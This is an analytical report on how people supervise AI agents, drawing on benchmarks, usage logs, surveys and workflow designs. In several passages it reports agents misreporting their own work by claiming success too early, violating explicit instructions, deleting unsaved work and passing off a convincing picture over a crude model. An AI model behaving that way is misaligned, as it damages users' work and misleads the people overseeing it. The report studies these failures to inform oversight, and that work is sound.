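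Part of the rise up to July may have come from better tools and larger budgets. The 2025 agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent to do a job that would otherwise fall to a human reviewer. This critic assessed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center reports that this improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

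Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement was easy when almost every project failed, since two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. High agreement is harder to reach now that four projects in ten pass, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

### What a success rate of 41.3% saves

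The benchmark compares agents working alone with people working alone. It doesn't measure how they perform together, but the break-even rule for delegation gives a rough estimate. If failed attempts are worthless and the person recognises them all, delegating saves time when instruction and review take less than 41.3% as long as doing the job by hand. For the median project of 11.5 hours, that limit is 4 hours 45 minutes. With the October 2025 figure of 2.5%, it was 17 minutes, and the graders' check alone took 11 minutes on average.

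Someone who spends an hour per project instructing the agent and reviewing its work would need 7.75 hours on average, including time to redo the agent's failures, and would save 3.75 hours. An hour is more realistic than the graders' 11 minutes because the graders didn't have to write the brief and could see what was missing by comparing the agent's work with a finished professional version.

This estimate uses the same success rate for short and long projects. The formula for step-by-step tasks predicts more failures on longer ones, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates in July were flat or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer. The agents could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished digital art or coding in minutes that would take a professional hours. The kind of work is therefore a better guide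 to whether an agent will succeed than its length. Suppose all the successes fall in half of the projects and the client knows which half. Delegating only that half raises the average saving across all projects from 3.75 hours to 4.25, because the client no longer reviews attempts that were bound to fail.

A failed attempt can still save the person a share s of the work, which raises the limit on instruction and review from p to p + (1 − p)s. If the person wastes time trying to repair it, s is negative and the limit falls.

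| What a failed attempt does for the person | Limit, as a share of the job | Limit on an 11.5-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 4.7 hours |
| Saves a quarter of the work | 56% | 6.4 hours |
| Saves half of the work | 71% | 8.1 hours |
| Adds a quarter to the work | 27% | 3.1 hours |

Which row applies depends on how the agent failed. In 2025, evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' results, missing parts in 35.7% and poor quality in 45.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, which saves a client almost nothing. A person could more easily fix a report that lacks only one chart.

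Recognising a failure can require professional software. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this, and an AI reviewer might have too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI reviewer and adjusted it until it matched human graders on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. At least 28 of the 43 projects it passed should have failed.

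Failed attempts also cost money. Fable 5 succeeded in about one of six attempts, so if every run had used its full $150 limit, each accepted project would have cost $950, more than the professionals' average price of $633. Most runs stopped short of the limit, so the actual cost was lower. At Fable 5.2's success rate, spending $150 per attempt would come to about $360 per accepted project.

### Office work with an expert reviewer

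GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, recorded how long experts take to review an agent's work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals averaging 14 years' experience. Patwardhan and colleagues published results for 220 of them. Graders from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the work, one of them by a human expert. This comparison is fairer than the one in the Remote Labor Index, where graders know which version is the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally named itself. Judging the work was also hard, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

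The best model tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average and reviewing a result took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to calculate the GPT-5 speedups described earlier, the equivalent figures for OpenAI's older models, and the cost savings.

| Model | Win rate | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts | Cost saving with repeated attempts |
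|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.63× |

(Values below 1 mean that the expert would do better without the model.)

An expert who kept retrying GPT-4o would have taken more than twice as long as one working by hand, because each good result required eight reviews on average. The estimates for repeated attempts assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, so they overstate the benefit of retrying if the model keeps failing on the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the estimates also leave out a benefit, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review the next version faster.

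Treating every loss as a failure also understates the saving. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing results and rated about 29% bad or catastrophic and nearly half acceptable but weaker. They preferred the other 23% to the human's version. If a client accepts everything except the bad and catastrophic results, the expert has to redo only 18% of all tasks. A single attempt by the model then makes the expert about 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12, but the client gets weaker work. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer catches the 3% of losses rated catastrophic (roughly one task in 55), such as a wrong diagnosis.

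All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. If a newer one won 80% of comparisons and review still took 109 minutes, letting it attempt each task once would make the expert about 2.1 times as fast.

Agents from late 2026 still leave a lot of office work unfinished. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reports scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

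People need to give some kinds of help only once. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general instruction telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its output rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points, with no extra work for the reviewer on each task. But people have to supply context for each task. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

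### Sending failed work back with comments

A reviewer who rejects a result can also explain what is wrong and let the agent try again. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UpBench* on 322 real Upwork jobs. They work for Upwork, which earns its money from human freelancers and so has a commercial interest in finding that agents need them.

The jobs were simple, well-defined and fixed-price. Expert freelancers broke each one into 5 to 20 requirements, and a job counted as complete only if the agent met all the critical and important ones. When an agent failed, a freelancer marked each requirement as passed or failed and commented on it, and the agent revised its work.

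| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Failed jobs retried | Jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 159 | 37 (23%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 222 | 40 (18%) |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 237 | 45 (19%) |

(The numbers of jobs follow from the published percentages.)

After feedback from an expert, agents completed about one in five of the jobs they had failed. The second attempt was no more likely to succeed than the first, and with Claude it was much less likely (23% against 40%), evidently because the remaining jobs were harder. This is a reason to distrust GDPval's estimates for repeated attempts, at least for a model that fails on the same kinds of task each time.

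The comments may not account for all the rescued jobs. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents retry without feedback, so some of the gain could come from the second attempt alone. An AI critic like the one in the Remote Labor Index tests might also have supplied some of the same comments without using anyone's time.

According to the instructions to freelancers, each requirement should take less than one or two minutes to check, so a job with ten requirements would take up to 20 minutes. Rescuing one job took four to six retries, so checking the revised versions would take up to roughly an hour and a half to two hours per rescue, plus the original review and the time to write comments. That is worthwhile if the alternative is a day's work by hand, but not if a freelancer could do the job in an hour.

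Switching models could achieve more than adding a reviewer. Claude completed 39.8% of the jobs without feedback, more than the 33.5% GPT-5 completed with it. In engineering and architecture, the largest category with 91 jobs, feedback raised GPT-5's completion rate from 30% to 51% and Claude's from 56% to 60%. Much of the reviewers' effort on GPT-5 may have gone into problems that a better-suited agent would have avoided. These agents had no web access and only simple tools, so current agents should need less of this kind of help on simple jobs.

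Yi and colleagues also give a rule that feedback is worth paying for if the job's value exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. If feedback costs an average of $20 per job and raises the success rate by 11.5 percentage points, as it did with Claude, it makes sense for jobs worth more than $174. In their simulation, agents alone were best for the least valuable jobs, agents with feedback for those in the middle, and people alone for the most valuable. The boundaries depend on 2025 success rates. A better agent fails less often, which reduces both the cost of feedback and the gain from it.

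### Guiding an agent through research

Freelance briefs describe a result that somebody already knows how to produce. In research, the person may have to decide which problem is worth attempting and whether an unfamiliar answer is right. The evidence on research projects consists of individual cases.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Most of the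 human guidance was project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. One agent rejected the central mathematical idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two then developed it together.

In a second project, the same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The researcher contributed mainly by keeping the model working on a hard problem. Early runs ended with Claude concluding that it could find nothing. The researcher told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and Claude rewrote the instructions for its agents. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages. One rejected Claude's proposal to switch to a different cipher, and the other two told it to stop looking for easy results.

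Checking that result took far more human effort than directing the work. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Learning enough cryptography to validate it and writing the paper took several hundred hours. HAWK was easier to check because the researchers could run the whole attack on a computer and see whether it worked.

A computer could also do much of the checking for the same model's later attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher designed for low-power devices. The researchers could pick a random key and see whether the attack recovered it within a few hours. The AES attack requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, far too many to try in practice, so people had to check the argument itself.

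These cases are good evidence of augmentation. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before a researcher from outside the specialty, working with Claude, found the weakness. The cases are much weaker evidence of synergy, because showing synergy requires knowing what the agent would have done alone. For HAWK, a fair comparison would run the same model on the problem without the researcher, and again with a specialist guiding it. The AES project comes closest to such a comparison, since Claude gave up before the researcher encouraged it and succeeded afterwards. But as with the retried Upwork jobs, another attempt might have helped even without the encouragement.

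Successful cases also leave out the time people spend guiding agents on problems the agents never solve. Anthropic and academic partners have released CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing models. Researchers could randomly assign a human guide to half of its problems and record the guide's hours on each one, solved or not. That would show whether guidance improves the results and how many hours of guidance each additional result takes.

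## Usage logs and surveys: how people supervise agents in practice

People at work choose how closely to supervise an agent, whereas in experiments the researchers decide how much a person can do for it and often pay the person to be attentive. Companies that make agents record some of their users' choices, and Anthropic has published the most detail, about its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in what the figures show, and outsiders can't inspect the logs.

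### Longer runs and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn lasts until Claude Code finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

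The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people gradually came to trust the models more, and that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Turn length is weak evidence for this, because a faster model would seem less autonomous if it finished the same job in a shorter turn.

Supervision also changed with experience:

| Users | Sessions on full auto-approve | Turns the user interrupted |
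|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% | 5% |
| Experienced | Over 40% | About 9% |

People who auto-approve every action interrupt the agent more, because interrupting is their only way to stop it in the middle of a turn. Someone who approves each action by hand can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt.

The change of mode probably explains only part of the increase. Suppose that habits within each mode stayed the same and only the share of auto-approve sessions rose, from 20% to 40%. For the overall interruption rate to go from 5% to 9%, people on auto-approve would have to interrupt 21% of turns and people approving by hand only 1%, which is an unlikely gap. Experienced users may also notice trouble sooner or attempt harder tasks, which Anthropic found involve more interruptions. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may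 have worked differently from the start.

Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
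| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least one in seven interruptions came from people who either had what they needed or wanted to continue the work themselves, so not every interruption is a correction.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions outnumbered users' interruptions. This is more encouraging than the experiments in which agents hardly ever asked for help, but Anthropic acknowledges that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

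Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with better models needing less correction. It doesn't conflict with the finding that experienced users interrupt more often, because that finding compares interruptions per turn across users, while the staff figures compare interventions per session over time. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded, and employees of an AI company are not typical users.

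Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes classified a call as having human involvement when it had none, for example when the agent was only processing a message that a person had written. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

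A rate of 0.8% per action can still add up over a long task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most long tasks carry a lower risk and a few a much higher one.

### What people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that many people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic published the figure in August to support a change that removed most of the prompts.

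The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so the same people who routinely approve commands evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. A plan describes the work in words, while it is still easy to change, whereas a single command may be hard to understand without the commands around it.

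By June 2026, 62% of users had already reduced the number of prompts at some point, either by turning off permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

On 14 August, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, unless the user had already set another default. A second program now reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Permission prompts return only if the program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. February's auto-approve figures describe an older default, under which people had to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Under the new default, a session without prompts no longer shows that the user decided to trust the agent.

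### Who makes the decisions

Approvals and interruptions show how people control an agent's actions but not who shaped the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) used a model to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do and what would count as finished, while execution decisions were about details such as which files to change and which commands to run.

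On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took an average of about ten actions per user prompt. That average rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and fell to about eight when the user kept control of execution.

The 70% figure may overstate how much people steer. A transcript shows who settled a question, but not whether they would have settled it the same way without the agent. If a user picks the option that Claude recommends, a reader of the transcript could reasonably credit the decision to either of them. The analysts in Anthropic's later trial formally made every decision but mostly sided with the agent.

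The same study found that sessions went better when the user seemed to know the subject. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. Because the rating was specific to the task, an accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which reconciliation rules the program had to enforce.

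The model then judged whether the user had achieved their goal. For a "verified success", the transcript also had to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When partial success counted and hard evidence wasn't required, the rates were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the other users.

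Expertise also seemed to matter when sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Of these sessions, 19% of those by novices ended in failure without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Having a job in software made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

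Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and separated users in software jobs from the rest. This rules out some alternative explanations, such as experts doing more of the easy kinds of work, but not differences in difficulty among tasks that the model classified the same way.

The measures also overlap. Someone who tells Claude to run the tests gives the model a reason to rate them as an expert, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. Two people could get equally good code, but only the one who asked for tests would have a verified success. The looser measure is less open to this problem and shows a gap of about the same size between novices and intermediates. But even with that measure, failure could make a user look like a novice, because someone whose session is going badly may write vaguer prompts and accept more corrections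 from Claude.

A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly assigning people tasks inside or outside their own field. Everyone would use the same agent, and someone who had not seen the transcripts would grade the results.

### Coding sessions outside Anthropic

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and AI agents, collected by researchers at Stanford. Most of the sessions used Claude Code. The developers had installed a logging tool made by the company Entire.io and agreed to publish the logs with their code. By September 2026, the data covered about eight months.

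| Measure, for Claude Code | Anthropic, to February 2026 | SWE-chat, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | About 42 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% to 9% | 3.5% to 5.2% |
| Turns in which Claude asked for clarification | More than users interrupted | About 3% |

Both sources show many short turns and a few very long ones, but they differ on whether Claude asks more often than users interrupt. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how rarely Claude asked in their data. The difference may be partly due to how questions were counted. SWE-chat appears to count only questions Claude asks with a special tool for presenting options, so it would miss questions typed as ordinary text.

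Users interrupted few turns but objected to many results. They interrupted or pushed back on 50% of prompts, counting corrections, rejections and reports of failure after a turn had ended. How much close supervision this shows depends on what counts as pushback. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They counted only breakdowns that a developer's objection made visible and that a second check confirmed. In sessions run from the command line, as SWE-chat's are, they found about one breakdown for every 20 user messages. One breakdown can lead to several objections, but much of what SWE-chat counts as pushback is probably ordinary refinement of a request.

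Most of the 16,118 breakdowns took up the developer's time without damaging anything. Only 8.5% affected the code or the wider system, nearly always in ways that were easy to reverse. Eleven were hard to undo, including one in which an agent deleted unsaved work while rewriting a project's history. The most common problem was the agent violating an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of breakdowns. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

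Only 9% of the breakdowns had a resolution visible in the transcript. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of cases and without prompting in 3%. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves in general, because a mistake entered the dataset only if a developer complained about it, which leaves out most of the mistakes that agents caught unaided. The team had funding from Google, Adobe and the National Science Foundation, and one author works at Google.

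Unlike Anthropic's studies, SWE-chat also links sessions to the code that developers kept. Users committed (saved to the project) 59% of the code the agents wrote and discarded most of the rest. That share was 44% in the first release in April, but the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases, so better agents may not be the reason for the rise.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. These sessions took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 minutes when the person and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues suggest from such figures that the push for full autonomy may be counterproductive. However, the times exclude any code-writing people did before or after the session, which makes shared work look faster than it was. The security results don't have this problem. An automatic scanner found 0.47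 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.15 where both contributed and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The kinds of project may still differ between these groups, since people may let an agent write everything only when security matters less.

The success and survival rates exclude sessions in which the user gave up and kept nothing, because the logging tool publishes a session only if it has accompanying code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

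### After the agent submits its code

On shared projects, supervision continues when the agent submits a pull request for others to review. The earliest figures, now out of date, come from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without an agent. Projects accepted 84% of the Claude Code requests and 91% of the others. Among accepted requests, 55% of those written with Claude Code needed no further changes, compared with 59% of the others. Revisions were of similar size in both groups, and nearly half of the revised requests needed bug fixes.

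Two studies of AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, give very different impressions of how much people contribute:

- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked at who wrote the commits, the individual saved changes, in 3,940 accepted requests from four agents. Agents wrote an average of 79% of the commits in each request, and wrote all of them in 54% of requests.
- Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read through 364 accepted requests and found that reviewers had given feedback or added commits in only 15%.

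*Who Finishes the Job?* found that people intervened in 46% of accepted requests, while Peralta and colleagues found 15%. One reason for the gap is that Peralta and colleagues counted only reviewers, and the developer who ran the agent may add commits before a reviewer sees the work. Another is that the studies covered different agents. OpenAI's Codex supplied almost half of Peralta and colleagues' sample, and reviewers visibly intervened in only one of its 167 requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* excluded Codex, and doing the same in the other sample raises the 15% to 28%.

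Reviewer involvement also varied widely by agent. Reviewers contributed to 59% of the accepted requests from GitHub Copilot and 23% of those from Devin, another coding agent. These differences do not show that Codex needs less supervision, because developers can work with an agent in private until the code is ready to submit, and projects have different review habits. Peralta and colleagues also did not measure effort, so a one-word comment counts the same as an afternoon of rewriting.

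### What workers report

Surveys can cover time and habits that logs don't record. In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. In the results, published as *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the site's 2025 survey. About 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

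Stack Overflow ran the survey itself and recruited respondents through an open invitation (*Human input needed*, 2026), so people with strong views on agents may have been more likely to answer. Part of the rise since 2025 could come from a change in who responded. Stack Overflow also didn't ask respondents how many hours they spent supervising agents.

The caution people report is compatible with the many Claude Code sessions that started without permission checks. Someone who runs ten sessions a day appears ten times in that day's log but only once in a survey. Respondents can also interpret "autopilot" differently, and a developer who approves 97% of prompts without much thought can truthfully answer that they never let the agent run unsupervised.

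The best-known estimate of supervision time comes from Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* describes a survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mostly on a computer. rawveg (2026), in *Botsitting*, dates the survey to December 2025 and January 2026, although Glean published the results only in June. Respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting":

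| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging its mistakes | 1.7 |

(The three activities account for 6.2 of the 6.4 hours.)

Glean subtracts the 6.4 hours of extra work from the 11 hours respondents estimated they saved, which leaves 4.6. But respondents may have already allowed for that work in their estimates, in which case the saving is the full 11 hours. Otherwise, Glean may be subtracting too little. It reports that botsitting takes up 37% of the time people spend on AI, and that learning the tools and building agents takes another 27%. If the 37% corresponds to the 6.4 hours, the 27% is about 4.7 hours, and subtracting that too would leave no saving.

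We can't tell from the answers which of these is correct, and the answers themselves may be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much time they saved. People may judge the hours they spend on checking more accurately than the hours they would otherwise have needed, because they actually did the checking. The survey also covered AI tools in general, not just agents. Chatbot users have to move information in and out themselves, while an agent could often fetch it without help.

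Glean has a reason to stress missing company context, the biggest item on its list, because workplace AI platforms promise to solve that problem. Its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), names academic partners at Stanford, Berkeley and Harvard, but the survey is still the company's own.

In the survey, about 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked, and 12% said they had knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong. These admissions are harder to explain as marketing. For these workers, hours of supervision would be a poor measure of how well the work was checked.

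### What the logs leave out

Logs record clicks and messages, but not whether anyone was looking at the screen. Anthropic reports that Claude writes an average of 2,400 words per turn. Reading all of that takes ten minutes at about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, and a typical session has four such turns. Some users may read every word and others only the last line, but both would leave the same record if they then typed "looks good". An uninterrupted 45-minute turn could mean that the user watched throughout and saw nothing to correct, or that they were away from the screen.

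People also do much of the checking outside the product. A developer who dislikes a line of the agent's code can change it in an editor without telling the agent, and Tang and colleagues warn that their data are especially likely to miss small coding errors for this reason. Companies that build on Anthropic's models may have staff who approve the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. Public code review records can also leave out human checking. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but AI tools wrote all of the reviews in 58% of those cases, so only about 30% of all the requests had a recorded review involving a person. Maintainers may have read many of the others without commenting.

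Finally, logs don't show what the work was worth. Anthropic estimated the value of each session from the price of similar jobs on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27% between October and April. The estimate is based on the job the user brought to Claude, so it is the same whether the session succeeds or fails. Even a verified success may produce code that nobody runs. To learn what the work was worth, a company would have to follow the results for months after the session and ask the people who received them whether they would have paid for the work.

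## Where to place the person: designs for hybrid workflows

Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request but reject many of the agent's plans, so how much a person contributes depends partly on what the designer shows them and when. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Alone, it succeeds in 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). The table applies the earlier error-correction formula to seven ways of adding a person. It assumes that the person takes 15 seconds to read a step carefully, two seconds to click past it, one minute to read a plan or answer a question, and three minutes to do a final review.

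| Design | Person's time per run, without repairs | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous mode | 0 | 67% |
| Approval of every step, catching 90% of errors | 5 minutes | 96% |
| Approval of every step, catching 30% of errors | 40 seconds | 75% |
| Execution unless stopped, watching half the steps | 2.5 minutes | 80% |
| Approval of the plan | 1 minute | 73% |
| Approval of the one irreversible step | 15 seconds | 68% |
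| Escalation when the agent is unsure | about 1 minute | 75% |
| Final review that finds and repairs 80% of failed runs | 3 minutes | 93% |
| The same review for one run in ten | 18 seconds | 69% |

(The plan can reveal errors in only five of the 20 steps. The agent escalates 30% of its wrong steps and 5% of its correct ones, and the person always answers correctly. Otherwise, the person catches 90% of the errors in the steps they look at.)

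### Approving or vetoing each step

In the strictest design, the agent proposes each action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. The person can catch a wrong click or a dangerous command before it takes effect, but has to check 20 actions carefully per run. If they stop reading the proposals and their catch rate falls to 30%, most of the benefit disappears.

Even 30% may be optimistic. Hyrax, a website for software developers, describes a test by Anthropic in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who caught about 5% of ordinary mistakes would raise the success rate in the example from 67% to 68%. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the test to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But the decline within a session fits the approval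 fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

Some approval prompts don't tell even an attentive user enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, auto-approve let the action through. Some users turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not make clear what would happen to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. All the reports describe damage, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

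A person who approves steps one at a time can also miss a harmful combination. An agent might read a customer list, copy it into a document and share the document with a supplier. Each action may look normal, but together they leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval prompt that links each request to the earlier actions and describes their cumulative effect.

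An agent can carry out each step unless the person objects, as CowPilot does after a five-second wait. The person no longer has to click to approve each step, but still has to watch. They can catch the same mistakes as when approving every step, provided they are looking and can judge the step in time. If they leave the room, they get the agent's own success rate of 67%. The design suits slow, visible work such as browsing, but not deleting files, where a few seconds of inattention can lose one.

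### Approving the plan

The person has to read a plan only once per run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most informative displays, such as plans and previews of changes, accompany the rarest approval requests, while people make most daily decisions from the command alone.

Plan approval, which Magentic-UI extends into joint editing, can catch a misread goal or a missing stage, but not a mistake the agent makes later while following a good plan. That is why success reaches only 73% in the example. Adding a final review would raise it to 95% in four minutes, if the reviewer doesn't miss the same misunderstanding twice.

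*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what 248 people did with such a plan when they used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. About half could rewrite, add, delete or split the plan's steps. Separately, about half could approve each action as the agent carried out the plan, comment on it or specify a different one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old, so its success rates are only of historical interest.

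| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm setting (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Neither editing the plan nor checking the agent's actions clearly improved results on average. Each helped only where it let people fix the kind of mistake the agent made. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them, and nobody succeeded without being able to edit the plan. In the trip task, the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary after making a good plan, and some people who checked its actions corrected the choice. Editing did harm when the plan was already right, as in the alarm task.

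Participants could not tell which plans needed their help. He and colleagues asked them whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The published rates imply that the 127 people who couldn't edit plans trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because one of the flawed plans still produced the right result in about three quarters of runs. But the unedited currency plan never worked, and 84% of these people trusted it.

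Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. He and colleagues paid people involved in both stages for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30 because they took longer, yet these people succeeded only two percentage points more often than people who accepted everything. He and colleagues recommend fitting the involvement to the task and the user. To do that, a designer would need to know in advance where the agent is likely to go wrong, since the participants evidently couldn't tell.

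### Reviewing the result, and guarding what cannot wait

A final review takes about as long after 200 clicks by the agent as after 20, if the result is the same size. It can also reveal problems that no single step shows, such as a report that answers the wrong question. It fails when a flawed result looks right, as the notebooks with label leakage did. The reviewer in the example also has to repair 27 of every 100 runs. If each repair takes more than about eight minutes, attentive approval of every step would have been quicker.

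The 93% success rate also assumes that repair is possible. Suppose one of the 20 steps deletes files, and the agent deletes the wrong ones in 20 of 1,000 runs. A reviewer who notices all 20 errors afterwards can't restore the files without a backup. A person who checks that step beforehand and catches 90% of the errors reduces the wrong deletions to two. This check adds only one point to the overall success rate, but it prevents failures that can't be repaired.

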